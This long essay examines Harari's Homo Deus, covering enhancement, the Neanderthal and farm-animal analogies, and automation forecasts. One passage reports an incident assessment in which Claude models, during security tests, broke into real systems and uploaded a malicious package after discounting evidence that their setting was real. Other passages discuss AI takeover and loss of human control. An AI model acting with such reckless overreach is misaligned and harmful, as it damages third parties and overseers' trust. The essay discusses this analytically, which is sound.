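# Harari's Homo Deus: would upgraded humans or AI treat us as Sapiens treated Neanderthals and other animals?

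## What Homo Deus argues

Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* is about the long-term future of the human species and what might end its dominance of the planet. It is the sequel to his bestseller *Sapiens*, which told how Homo sapiens, a species of ape he calls simply Sapiens, gained that dominance. Harari is an Israeli historian who trained in medieval and military history, took his doctorate at Oxford and teaches world history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He published *Homo Deus* in Hebrew in 2015 as *The History of Tomorrow*. A revised English edition came out in Britain in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017.

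Harari argues that people may use biotechnology and artificial intelligence to create beings far more capable than themselves. He then asks how such beings would treat ordinary humans, and proposes that the best evidence is how humans have treated other animals. The first of the book's three parts therefore covers humans and animals. The second covers humanism, which he describes as the worship of humankind, and the third covers the technologies that he thinks could bring humanism down.

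### From famine to godlike power

Harari starts by arguing that people have turned famine, plague and war from uncontrollable forces of nature into "manageable challenges". By his figures, famine and malnutrition killed about 1 million people in 2010, while obesity killed 3 million. The covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine have since made this part of the book seem too optimistic. But the rest of the argument depends little on it, requiring only that rich societies have money and talent to spare for new projects.

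He expects those projects to be immortality, happiness and divinity, by which he means the kind of abilities that gods and heroes have in Greek myths. He thinks pursuing the first two would lead to the third. Anyone who wants to abolish old age and misery must first gain control of the body's basic workings. In an extract from the book published by the news site Quartz, Harari argues that this control would probably also let people alter their organs, emotions and intelligence in almost any way they liked.

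Plenty of people recoil from this prospect. Harari, in *Homo Deus*, replies that societies will slide into it without ever choosing it outright, because no clear line separates healing from upgrading. Modern plastic surgery began with the facial injuries of the First World War, and surgeons now make fortunes from healthy people's noses. He expects genetics to go the same way:

- Parents who risk passing on a deadly disease have a clinic test their embryo.
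- Clinics fertilise several eggs, and parents pick the best embryo.
- Doctors replace faulty genes. The British Parliament voted in February 2015 to allow this for mitochondrial DNA, the small separate set of genes in the part of the cell that produces energy.
- Doctors rewrite genes, at first to prevent fatal illness and later to give a child a better memory or a sunnier temperament.

Parents who would rather not enhance their children worry that the neighbours will enhance theirs, and governments worry that rival countries will allow it. Harari concedes that the slide towards enhancement can stop. Eugenics fell from favour after the Second World War, and the trade in human organs has stayed marginal even though it could be very lucrative.

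### Three routes to upgrading

Biological engineering is the most conservative route. Engineers would rewrite the genes, hormones and brain circuits of the organic body. Harari takes this route seriously because he thinks fairly small changes of this sort turned Homo erectus, an earlier human species that made flint knives, into a species that makes spaceships. A few more changes might transform us just as much.

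Cyborg engineering means "combining organic with inorganic parts", Harari said in an interview that MPR News carried as *Are cyborgs in our future?* (2017). His example is a doctor who never leaves her office in Stockholm but operates in Tokyo, in Chicago and on a space station, using bionic eyes and hands that she controls over the internet. The remaining route, which includes artificial intelligence, uses no organic parts and replaces the brain with software.

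The first two routes lead to upgraded humans, who would still have human ancestors and organic brains. Engineering non-organic beings leads to machines. Harari tends not to separate the two, but the difference becomes important once he asks how the new beings would behave. In his post *On Homo Deus*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Harari also leaves out the possibility that engineers might copy individual human brains into computers and run them as software. Hanson calls these copies "ems", and he thinks they could be conscious and could keep many human values for an important period. One of his readers objected that ems are just a kind of non-organic being, which seems right. But Harari expects computers to stay unlike humans for a long time, and an em would be like a human from the start.

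### Three threats to liberal humanism

Liberal humanism, in Harari's account, is the belief that each person's experience and free choice are the source of value and authority. Harari lists three developments that could make it obsolete in this century:

1. Humans lose their economic and military usefulness, so the economic and political system stops attaching much value to them.
2. The system still values humans collectively, but no longer as unique individuals.
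3. The system still values some unique individuals, but only an elite of upgraded humans.

None of these would show that liberalism is false. Harari argues that liberal ideas succeeded partly because mass armies and factories needed large numbers of people. Revolutionary France proclaimed the equal rights of citizens and conscripted the whole nation within a few years, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. If machines do the fighting and the work, leaving what he calls a "useless class", equal rights lose that support.

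Harari gives a different cause for the loss of individual value. Algorithms may come to know people better than they know themselves, and people may then let algorithms decide what they study or whom they marry. He connects this with Dataism, the view that a thing's worth depends on what it contributes to data processing.

Open Source Ecology's notes on *Homo Deus* reproduce its main passage on the upgraded elite. Harari writes that liberalism can accept a billionaire living in a château and a peasant living in a hut because it values their experiences equally, but that it would have more trouble with "real gaps in physical and cognitive abilities". In a talk also titled *Homo Deus* at the Carnegie Council in New York, Harari (2017) said that kings had only imagined themselves more capable than peasants. Technology could make the difference real, he said, and it would then be almost impossible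 to close.

The worst case for ordinary people combines two of these developments. An upgraded elite would hold power and would no longer need anyone else's labour.

### The comparison in two versions

Harari's guess at how such an elite might behave comes in his opening chapter. He calls the human–animal relationship "the best model we have for future relations between superhumans and humans". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

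1. People will probably use technology to create upgraded humans.
2. Upgraded humans would exceed ordinary humans in intelligence and power, much as ordinary humans exceed other animals.
3. Nobody can yet observe how superhumans treat humans, so the best guide is the most similar relationship that people can observe.
4. That relationship is the one between humans and other animals, and humans have been neither just nor merciful in it.
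5. Therefore upgraded humans might treat ordinary humans as humans have treated animals.

The version about AI comes at the end of the second chapter. There Harari puts a string of questions, which amount to this:

1. Computer programs may come to exceed humans in intelligence and power.
2. Most people would say that such a program still had no right to exploit or kill humans for its own ends.
3. If so, greater intelligence and power do not by themselves give one kind of being the right to exploit another.
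4. Humans exploit and kill pigs, and it is doubtful that they can point to some further "magical spark" that pigs lack and an AI could never acquire.
5. Therefore humans must either give up their claimed right over pigs or accept that a superior AI would have the same right over them.

The argument about upgraded humans is a prediction by analogy, while the one about AI concerns moral consistency. The AI argument doesn't predict how an AI would behave, because an AI could harm people even if it had no right to. Readers easily merge the two. For instance, the Financial Times review *Planet of the Apps* (2016) asks whether computers will treat us "as we treat chickens today". Turning the AI argument into such a forecast requires an extra premise about what an AI would want.

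Harari's own definitions make that premise awkward. He uses "intelligence" for the ability to solve problems and "consciousness" for the ability to feel things. In the third chapter, he describes the mind as a flow of subjective experiences, each involving sensation and desire. He writes that a robot with a low battery may drive to a socket and plug itself in, but it feels no hunger and craves nothing. He thinks intelligence is "decoupling" from consciousness, since machines solve more and more problems without feeling anything. On these definitions, even a highly intelligent machine would have no desires in the human sense. Yet in his question about pigs, Harari imagines an AI exploiting humans to further "its own needs and desires".

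The passages are compatible if "desires" there just means goals. The robot takes the electricity whether or not it feels anything, and a more powerful machine could take other things in the same way. But the argument still needs an explanation of where the machine's goals come from and why they would conflict with human ones. Upgraded humans are less of a puzzle because they would presumably start out with human appetites.

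### Neanderthals, Homo erectus and pigs

The comparison is often made with Neanderthals, extinct humans who were close relatives of Sapiens, but Harari also uses Homo erectus. In *Sapiens* he wrote that the world's future masters would probably be "more different from us than we are from Neanderthals". Jennifer Senior quoted this line in her New York Times review, which History News Network excerpted as *Yuval Noah Harari foresees a god-like future for humans*. Harari said almost the same in his Carnegie Council talk. In the extract from *Homo Deus* that Quartz published, he writes that bioengineers may create "godlings" who are as different from Sapiens as Sapiens are from Homo erectus. The statements are compatible because Homo erectus is a more distant relative of Sapiens than Neanderthals are.

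But these lines all describe the size of the gap and leave open how the more advanced party treats the other. Neanderthals appear in the first chapter of *Homo Deus*, where Harari tells the reader that in an upgraded world "you will feel like a Neanderthal hunter in Wall Street". The hunter's trouble is that he doesn't belong there and has nothing to contribute, not that anyone is attacking him. The second chapter comes closer to the question of treatment when Harari says, in one sentence, that Stone Age Sapiens drove all the other human species to extinction. He mentions this alongside the loss of large animals in Australia and America and builds no separate argument on it.

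Harari suggests that readers who want to know how "super-intelligent cyborgs" might treat people look at how humans treat "their less intelligent animal cousins", and the examples he develops at length are farm animals. He cautions that this is "not a perfect analogy", only the best archetype that people can observe rather than imagine. Popular versions tend to drop this caution. Even the best observable archetype may be a poor guide to how cyborgs would treat people.

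### What kind of forecast this is

Harari qualifies his prediction that humankind will pursue immortality, happiness and divinity in four ways. The prediction concerns humankind as a whole, and most individuals will play little or no part. It is not a recommendation, and the pursuit may prove a big mistake. It is about what people will attempt, which may well differ from what they achieve. He offers it mainly as a way of discussing present choices, and writes that if "the discussion makes us choose differently" and the prediction fails, "all the better".

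The last of these reflects Harari's broader view that people, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. His example is Karl Marx, who predicted that workers would overthrow capitalism in the leading industrial countries. Harari argues that capitalists read Marx too and improved workers' lives enough to prevent the revolution.

Harari sometimes makes firmer claims than this. He closed the Carnegie Council talk by saying that its scenarios "are not forecasts", only possibilities, but earlier in the talk he had called it "very likely" that Homo sapiens as we know it will disappear within a century or two. Asked about politics in the Middle East, he declined to predict, though he said he would stand behind the prediction that AI will fundamentally change the job market.

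Another of Harari's claims is hard to reconcile with the comparison. He writes that once people can re-engineer minds, history will give way to a process that present-day minds cannot comprehend, so predicting the world of 2100 is "a waste of time". If nobody can say what beings with a different kind of mind would do, we can probably learn little about it from how people treat pigs. He could answer that a weak guide is better than none, but the comparison would then be a prompt for thought, with little value as evidence.

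Hanson rejects the claim about incomprehensible minds, arguing that researchers already understand a good deal about how features of minds affect behaviour and can learn more. More broadly, he complains that Harari's claims are either "too weak to allow much disagreement", such as the claim that the pursuit of happiness through drugs will "reshape" politics, or strong but made without any argument. His examples of the strong claims are that Homo sapiens will gradually merge with its machines rather than be exterminated in a robot revolt, and that the attempt to upgrade humans is likely to change the world beyond recognition this century.

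That is partly unfair, because Harari does argue that upgrading would come gradually, as healing slides into enhancement. He was also closer than Hanson on one question of timing. He suspected that experts who called genetically engineered babies "very far away" might mean only twenty years, and Hanson objected that many experts meant centuries. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, although the edit was meant to protect them from HIV and came nowhere near making them superhuman.

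Harari's stated purpose is a fairly good defence against the complaint about weak claims, since somebody who wants to start a discussion about choices can reasonably say "this might happen". *More Than Human*, a favourable review in The American Scholar, treats the book as that kind of work, a reflection on what the species might become if current trends continue. The purpose is a much weaker defence of the strong claims. People choosing which dangers to prepare for need some idea of how likely each one is, and Harari tells them to discount a robot revolt without giving a reason in that passage. He also counts a failed prediction as a success if the warning caused the failure. That may be sensible for an author, but it makes his forecasting record very hard to score.

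## How Sapiens treated Neanderthals and animals, and whether the comparison holds

Harari's forecast about superior beings relies on what Sapiens did to other species, but his moral argument about pigs doesn't depend on that history and would hold even if Sapiens had never met Neanderthals.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

In *Sapiens*, Harari was less sure why the Neanderthals disappeared than he is in *Homo Deus*. The earlier book describes an "interbreeding theory", in which Sapiens spread out of Africa and merged with the people they met, and a "replacement theory", in which Sapiens replaced those people with little or no mixing. He accepts that some mixing happened, because geneticists had reported in 2010 that 1 to 4 per cent of the DNA of people in Europe and the Middle East came from Neanderthals. But he thinks it was too rare to count as a merger. He suggests that Sapiens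 may have been better at getting food, or that competition may have turned into genocide, and remarks that "Tolerance is not a Sapiens trademark." In *Homo Deus* he blames Sapiens outright, without offering the alternatives.

Later work has dated the mixing more closely. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, sequenced DNA from people who lived at Ranis in Germany about 45,000 years ago. They traced the Neanderthal segments to a single episode of mixing 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, which all non-Africans sequenced so far share. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) compared more than 300 genomes and found a single extended period of mixing between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Sümer and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3 per cent of non-African ancestry is Neanderthal, while the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for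 Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) gives 1 to 2 per cent.

Sapiens may have absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding with them. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculate that small groups of Sapiens repeatedly joining Neanderthal bands could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. Their model gives neither side any advantage except that Sapiens were far more numerous. But if absorption had happened everywhere, late Neanderthals should carry recent Sapiens DNA. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) report none in the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years that have usable nuclear DNA. All 13 early Sapiens genomes from the same era in Eurasia have Neanderthal ancestry. Absorption looks like a partial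 explanation at best, though this evidence doesn't rule it out, because children of mixed couples may mostly have grown up among Sapiens and much of the mixing probably took place outside northwestern Europe.

Neanderthals may also have been too few to last. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated small populations over 10,000 years and left out competition with Sapiens altogether. The factor that mattered most was the Allee effect, the fall in birth rates when people are so thinly spread that they struggle to find mates and helpers. In the model, the fraction of women giving birth each year is

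0.33 × N / (N + A),

where N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. With no Allee effect, a woman has a child about every three years. For a population of 1,000, all ten simulated runs ended in extinction once A reached 301. The fraction then drops to about 0.25, or a child every four years. Recent hunter-gatherers have birth intervals of anything from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the fatal slowdown would have looked quite ordinary.

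Inbreeding had little effect in these simulations except in very small groups, and the newer DNA evidence also counts against it as the main cause of the extinction. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations over time and no sign of mating between close relatives. In *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026), team member Benjamin Peter says the population "does not seem to be dying out".

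Vaesen and colleagues show only that small numbers could have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct. They also say Neanderthal numbers had been low for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be quite a coincidence if Neanderthals died out by chance just as Sapiens arrived. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reports that Neanderthals had recovered from an earlier contraction, spreading back across Europe from southwestern France after about 65,000 years ago. The next time their range broke up, Sapiens were moving into the land Neanderthals would have needed for another recovery.

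Sapiens need not have slaughtered Neanderthals to contribute to their extinction. *Living on the edge*, a population model from 2019, suggests that violence could explain only local losses, because Neanderthals lived so far apart. In the same model, a drop of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children wiped out the whole population within 2,000 years. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that researchers have not substantiated claims of direct confrontation. The best guess is that Sapiens contributed mainly by occupying land, and that they had children with some of the people they displaced.

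### Extinct mammals and farm animals

Large mammals are a clearer case of killing. Harari writes in *Homo Deus* that Sapiens drove about half of the planet's large land mammals to extinction before farming began. Researchers still argue about how much climate contributed, but hunting probably caused a good deal of the loss. Hunters could have caused extinctions without intending to, by killing slow-breeding animals slightly faster than the animals could replace themselves.

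Farm animals have the opposite problem, since people want more of them because they are useful, and the animals suffer as a result. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

Hesketh, in *A Big History of the Future*, sums up Harari's forecast as people becoming like the Neanderthals "or perhaps like contemporary domesticated animals", but these two fates would be very different for ordinary people. If superior beings treated us as Sapiens treated Neanderthals, they would crowd us out over thousands of years and count some of us among their ancestors. To treat us like farm animals, they would need a use for us, since nobody would breed 80 billion animals without one. That fits badly with Harari's own expectation that most people will become economically useless. He writes mostly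 about pigs, but if most people do become useless, the displacement of the Neanderthals is the more relevant precedent.

### Would upgraded humans be a separate group?

The forecast about upgraded humans assumes two groups, one far above the other. Neanderthals and Sapiens had been separated for about half a million years and still had children together. Upgraded people would live in the same cities as everyone else. A child with one genetically upgraded parent would inherit roughly half of the changes, and children don't inherit drugs or implants. The gradual upgrading that Harari expects would also tend to produce a wide range of abilities, with people at every level.

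A sharp divide would therefore need social barriers as well as biological ones. The historian Michael Bess, whose book the Financial Times reviewed alongside *Homo Deus*, fears a "biologically based caste system" in which no amount of hard work could make an ordinary person competitive. This could happen, since castes have kept themselves apart for centuries through rules about marriage. But then the closest precedents are cases of people dominating other people, so the human–animal relationship doesn't look like the best model for how upgraded humans would treat us. Those precedents are hardly reassuring. By Harari's figures, disease and exploitation under the Spanish cut Mexico's population from 22 million in 1520 to under 2 million by 1580.

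The technology is also a long way from producing superhumans. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal Cell in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect, was promising couples a gain of more than six points. Gene editing and brain implants have achieved more, but as treatments. Doctors in Philadelphia built a gene-editing therapy for one baby's rare mutation in 2025, and implants let paralysed people control computers. Harari predicted that healing would come first, so this doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that any superior beings that appear soon will be machines.

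The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that upgraded humans, if they appeared, would not matter more morally than everyone else. He thinks moral status depends on a threshold: anyone who can reason about how to act and answer to others is a person, and all persons have the same basic standing. On this view, a brilliant mathematician has no stronger right to life than someone who struggles with fractions.

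Nicholas Agar disagrees in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* (2013). Stones have no moral status, mice have some and persons have more, and Agar sees no good reason to assume that persons have the highest possible status. Beings with a higher status might be entitled to sacrifice persons for some great benefit, much as people sacrifice animals in medical research. He concludes that we shouldn't create them. Agar can't say what extra capacity would give a being a higher status than persons, which makes his view hard to assess, though he can fairly reply that a mouse couldn't describe personhood either. Buchanan's view seems easier to defend. Their dispute affects the moral argument but not the forecast, since an upgraded elite could mistreat people who were fully its moral equals.

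### Would AI want anything from us?

In *Yuval Harari*, a 2017 interview for Vox, the journalist Ezra Klein raised two objections to Harari's forecast about AI, one of which was that clever people overrate cleverness and that humans may owe their dominance more to cooperation. Harari agreed about cooperation, which is his own thesis and which Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*, later called the "one major topic" of his bestsellers. But he replied that AI could be far better at cooperating than people are. Self-driving cars can form a single network, which human drivers can't. If an AI doctor in Timbuktu discovers a treatment, every other AI doctor can have it immediately.

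This is a good answer about what AI could do, but it is weaker on how AI would behave, because systems can share information without sharing any aim that conflicts with ours.

Klein also questioned whether an AI would have the motives that animals have. He argued that feelings drive animals to solve problems, and that the drive to reproduce lies behind those feelings. An AI has no such history, so he asked why a program that had mastered Go would want to master anything else. Harari conceded that AI wouldn't have desires in the human sense. Programmers would set the motives of the first generations, he said, but machine learning could then lead to behaviour that nobody can foresee. He added that people have "absolutely nothing in history" to prepare them for a superintelligence without consciousness. That is a reasonable case for worrying about AI, but it undercuts the comparison, which treats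 the history of animals such as pigs as a precedent.

Another difference is that people design AI, whereas Neanderthals had no say in what Sapiens wanted. Farmers breed animals to suit themselves and are the stronger party, but the people who design AI may end up weaker than what they make. Developers choose how to train a system and can test it before they release it.

This is reassuring only to the extent that the training works. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly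 and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

So an AI can do harm without malice or anything like hunger or greed, and Klein's point about missing drives doesn't rule out the forecast. But these incidents look more like careless pursuit of a task than like farming, because people had supplied the goal of breaking into things, and nothing in the incidents resembles an AI exploiting humans for purposes of its own.

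### Chickens, babies and control

By October 2026 Harari was making a simpler argument. At a London event reported in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said there is "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one" in history or evolution. "Chickens don't control humans," he said, and he expects the gap between AI and humans to be at least as big as the gap between humans and chickens.

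Taken literally, this is false. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it makes dogs bite. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave another counterexample, a baby controlling its mother. Hinton, who is very worried about AI himself, used the example to argue that developers should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI systems.

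The baby's control is narrow. It can get itself fed at three in the morning, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. It gets its way only because mothers have evolved a powerful urge to respond to crying. The right motives can therefore make up for a large gap in intelligence, but the example gives no reason to think that anyone knows how to instil them in a machine. Harari's rule still holds as a rough generalisation about beings that don't already care about each other. But AI developers can influence their systems, though imperfectly, whereas chickens never had a way to influence what humans care about.

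### The argument about pigs

Harari's moral argument about pigs doesn't depend on what an AI would do, so Klein's objections and Hinton's example of the baby don't affect it.

Norman Lewis, reviewing Harari in the online magazine Spiked, argues that human life is more precious than a pig's because people can think abstractly and imagine their goals before they act. This is the right kind of reply because it appeals to something other than power. But an AI might one day do those things better than we can. Lewis's answer, that computers are "as motiveless as a pocket calculator", was easier to accept in 2016 than it is now.

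Buchanan's threshold gives defenders of farming a better reply. If all persons have equal standing, however clever they are, and pigs fall short of personhood, then people could outrank pigs without a superior AI outranking people. But babies also fall short of the threshold, and hardly anyone thinks it's fine to exploit them. Defenders could say that babies will become persons, or that belonging to the human species matters in itself, but each claim needs its own argument. Harari's reasoning refutes the idea that more intelligence brings a right to exploit, but to conclude that people should stop farming pigs, he also needs the claim that a pig's suffering matters enough to outweigh what people gain from farming.

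Lewis also criticizes the forecast, calling Harari "an evangelical vegan" who is certain that our successors will treat us as he thinks we treat animals. "Certain" is unfair, since Harari himself calls the analogy imperfect, and his diet has no bearing on whether he is right. But the charge that he is projecting has some merit. People also pamper dogs and spend a lot of money protecting gorillas, and a writer who began with those animals would reach a much more optimistic forecast. Harari could answer that farm animals are more typical because they vastly outnumber pets and protected gorillas.

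Lewis also blames factory farming on the market rather than on human nature. He argues that animals are commodities and that producers treat them accordingly. If he is right, the forecast depends on what kind of economy the superior beings inherit. An AI running a profit-seeking company could face the same pressures as a chicken farmer.

The political theorist David Runciman, who reviewed the book for the Guardian in 2016, complained that Harari seems to care more about the fate of animals than that of people. Hesketh noticed the same detachment and found it "rather refreshing", given how humans have treated animals. Both are reactions to Harari's tone, and he could be cold about humanity's prospects and still be right about them and about pigs.

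### From robot revolt to loss of control

Harari dismissed a robot revolt in *Homo Deus*, and in 2017 he told Klein that whether robots would try to kill humans was not the big question. He was sure that humans would no longer dominate the Earth in 300 years, but said that whether they still would in 50 years was "a difficult question".

His language then became more alarmed. Fortune (2023) quoted him calling AI "an alien intelligence" that could end "the period dominated by human beings". While promoting his 2024 book *Nexus*, he told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that AI is an agent, not a tool. He explained the distinction to Jiménez Barca (2026) in *Yuval Noah Harari*, saying that a knife can't decide whether to murder somebody or cut salad, but an AI weapon on a drone could decide which building to hit.

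In August 2026 Harari gave The Economist a much shorter timetable, saying that AI will take control within ten years if people keep accelerating its development. The interview appeared in Russian as ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). He denied that this was inevitable, because people were still in charge and could choose differently. The same month, Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija i kraj ljudske dominacije* (2026) reported that he was still telling listeners not to expect killer robots running through the streets.

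Harari now describes something closer to a handover. In his main example, people let AI make more and more financial decisions, and the systems invent instruments too complex for any human to follow. We would be like cows, whose lives depend on cheque books and shares they can't understand. His interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether people would lose faith in such a system. He replied that trust might move from humans to AI, and that this was already happening with cryptocurrencies and news feeds.

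This version of the comparison is more plausible than the one about pigs. It only requires people to keep delegating decisions until they can't take them back, even if the AI has no appetites and gains nothing from hurting us. It is also easier to prevent, because regulators and banks can refuse to use financial products that nobody understands, though their record before the 2008 crash suggests that they may not.

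## The "useless class" and the concentration of wealth

Harari's forecast of a "useless class" doesn't require AI to have motives of its own, since employers might replace people with AI simply to save money. The forecast therefore avoids the hardest problem with his comparison between people and pigs. He told Klein that he meant people who are useless to the economic, military and political system, not to their mothers or children.

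### From farm work to office work

Most of the argument appears in an extract from *Homo Deus* that TED published, Harari's *The rise of the useless class* (2017), and he filled in the rest when he spoke to Klein:

1. People have two known kinds of ability to sell, physical and cognitive.
2. When machines took over physical work on farms and in factories, people moved into jobs that mainly require thinking.
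3. Machines are now taking over cognitive work as well, and nobody knows of a third kind of ability.
4. Most modern jobs are specialised and use few human abilities, so AI only has to match people in those few.
5. New jobs will appear, but AI may do them better too, and many people won't be able to retrain again and again.
6. The people it displaces will therefore be unemployable, not just unemployed.
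7. The system then loses its incentive to invest in them.

Harari points out that a robotic hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and bandage wounds, while a taxi driver or a cardiologist does much more specialised work. But even specialised jobs involve more tasks than they seem to. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. American hospitals were still short of radiologists nearly a decade later, partly because radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Such jobs still aren't safe, because if AI does half of the work, hospitals may need half as many radiologists unless they start ordering more scans.

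Machines have also taken over less physical work than the argument suggests. They plough and weave, but people still clean homes and mend pipes. Generative AI could write, draw and program before robots could do either of those jobs well. Some displaced office workers could therefore move into physical work for a while. Better robots would eventually take those jobs too, and Harari is right that nobody has identified a third human ability beyond the physical and the cognitive.

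### What the 47 per cent measured

Harari's main evidence is an estimate by two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47 per cent of American jobs are at high risk from computers. Working with machine-learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine features of each occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation.

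The program gives an occupation a score, f, and converts it into a probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−f)).

Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations in this way and counted those above 0.7 as high risk. A rating of 0.99 means that the program classed the job, with near certainty, among those the experts had called automatable. It does not measure the chance that workers will lose the job by a given date. Frey and Osborne write that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they leave out wages, regulation and public resistance.

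Harari nevertheless writes that there is a 99 per cent probability that telemarketers and insurance underwriters will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. He seems to have added 20 years to the paper's date. Frey and Osborne invited some of this confusion by suggesting that high-risk jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two" and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. But Harari also attributes archaeologists' low rating partly to the lack of profit in automating their work, and profit was not a factor in the ratings.

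Some of the paper's critics have misread it in the same way. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats the 47 per cent as a forecast of the share of jobs that would be eliminated within 20 years, and declares the forecast wrong after nine years.

In a 2016 working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9 per cent of jobs were automatable. They used a survey of what individual workers do, because people with the same job title often do different things. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent risk of automation, but about three-quarters of those clerks worked in teams or had face-to-face contact with people. A later OECD study estimated that 14 per cent of jobs were automatable and that another 32 per cent had a 50 to 70 per cent risk of automation.

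Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They fairly criticised the 9 per cent estimate for relying on workers' sex, education and income, which would make a female taxi driver with a doctorate look safer from automation than a man who had driven for decades. They also argued that variation within occupations hardly matters, since farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different tasks, yet nearly all of them ended up with tractors.

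Osborne and Frey's other defence was that their program predicted expert labels outside its training data better than the later OECD model did. This shows only that it reproduces the experts' judgments well. The experts had labelled waiters non-automatable, but the program classed them as automatable. Osborne and Frey cited the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the program was right, but Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

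About ten years after their original paper, Frey and Osborne argued that generative AI had weakened two of the barriers to automation they had relied on, creative and social intelligence. But they expected dealing with people in person to remain valuable.

### Four occupations ten years later

Harari lists telemarketers, cashiers, chefs and paralegals among the jobs most at risk. He mistakenly puts the risk for chefs at 96 per cent. The paper lists that figure for restaurant cooks and 10 per cent for chefs and head cooks. The table uses rounded figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

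| Occupation | Rating in 2013 | US employees in 2013 | US employees in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | about 230,000 | about 80,000 |
| Cashiers | 97% | about 3.3 million | about 3.3 million |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | about 1.0 million | about 1.4 million |
| Paralegals | 94% | about 270,000 | about 350,000 |

Employment of chefs and head cooks grew too. The number of cashiers held steady while total employment grew, so their share of jobs fell a little. Only telemarketing has collapsed. Automation is one likely reason, and another is that people have stopped answering calls from unknown numbers.

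The ratings were a poor guide to which jobs would disappear in the first ten years, but they could still prove a reasonable guide to which jobs disappear eventually. Harari's deadline of 2033 hasn't arrived, and chatbots that can draft a legal document only became widely available at the end of 2022.

### Why having a use may not pay the rent

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, under which someone who is worse at everything can still contribute by doing what they are least bad at. Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot body can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, while a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the AI could have written 2 reports but the person only half a report, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking.

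But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like for 1 dollar each, and a meal then costs 2 cents to cook, ignoring ingredients, nobody has to pay a person more than 2 cents per meal. A person who cooks 2 meals an hour can earn at most 4 cents in that hour, and would earn 1 cent writing reports instead.

The result depends heavily on the supply of AI. If AI were scarce and an hour of it cost 500 dollars, a meal would cost 10 dollars to cook and the same person could earn up to 20 dollars an hour. If AI were cheap, many goods would be cheaper too, and the 4 cents earned in an hour would still pay to have two meals cooked. But it wouldn't cover rent in central London, because AI can't increase the supply of land there.

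Being useless is therefore different from being unable to earn a living. The cook is useful, since there is more food with the cook than without, but can't live on the wages. Many pensioners do no paid work and live comfortably. Harari only needs to show that AI will make people's work pay too little to live on, even if they still have something to contribute. Whether it does depends on the price and quantity of AI as well as its abilities.

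### Would people still pay for people?

Klein was less convinced that people would run out of paid work. A huge share of Americans farmed in 1900 and very few did by 2000, and many of their descendants have jobs that nobody strictly needs, such as making podcasts. He argued that people decide what has value, and that if they can persuade themselves that old wine is worth a thousand dollars, they will find new things to pay each other for. He also thought people enjoy human company. A computer could teach him yoga, but he prefers a human teacher, and students want teachers even though they could read the books themselves.

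Harari replied that a doctor gives patients a warm feeling by reading their faces, their tone of voice and their words. He said computers would soon do this better, using sensors on or inside the body. He also doubted that displaced people could take the new jobs. Farm workers had moved into low-skilled factory work and then into low-skilled services, but a taxi driver who loses his job at 50 would find it very hard to become a yoga teacher.

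The reply about sensors answers only part of Klein's point, since some people may want a human teacher no matter how well a machine reads faces. Harari faced a similar objection at Davos in January 2026, when his host argued in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) that people would still value human writing, just as they would rather watch Usain Bolt than a faster robot. He asked her to choose between a human financial adviser with a life story and an AI with "zero emotions, but better financial advice".

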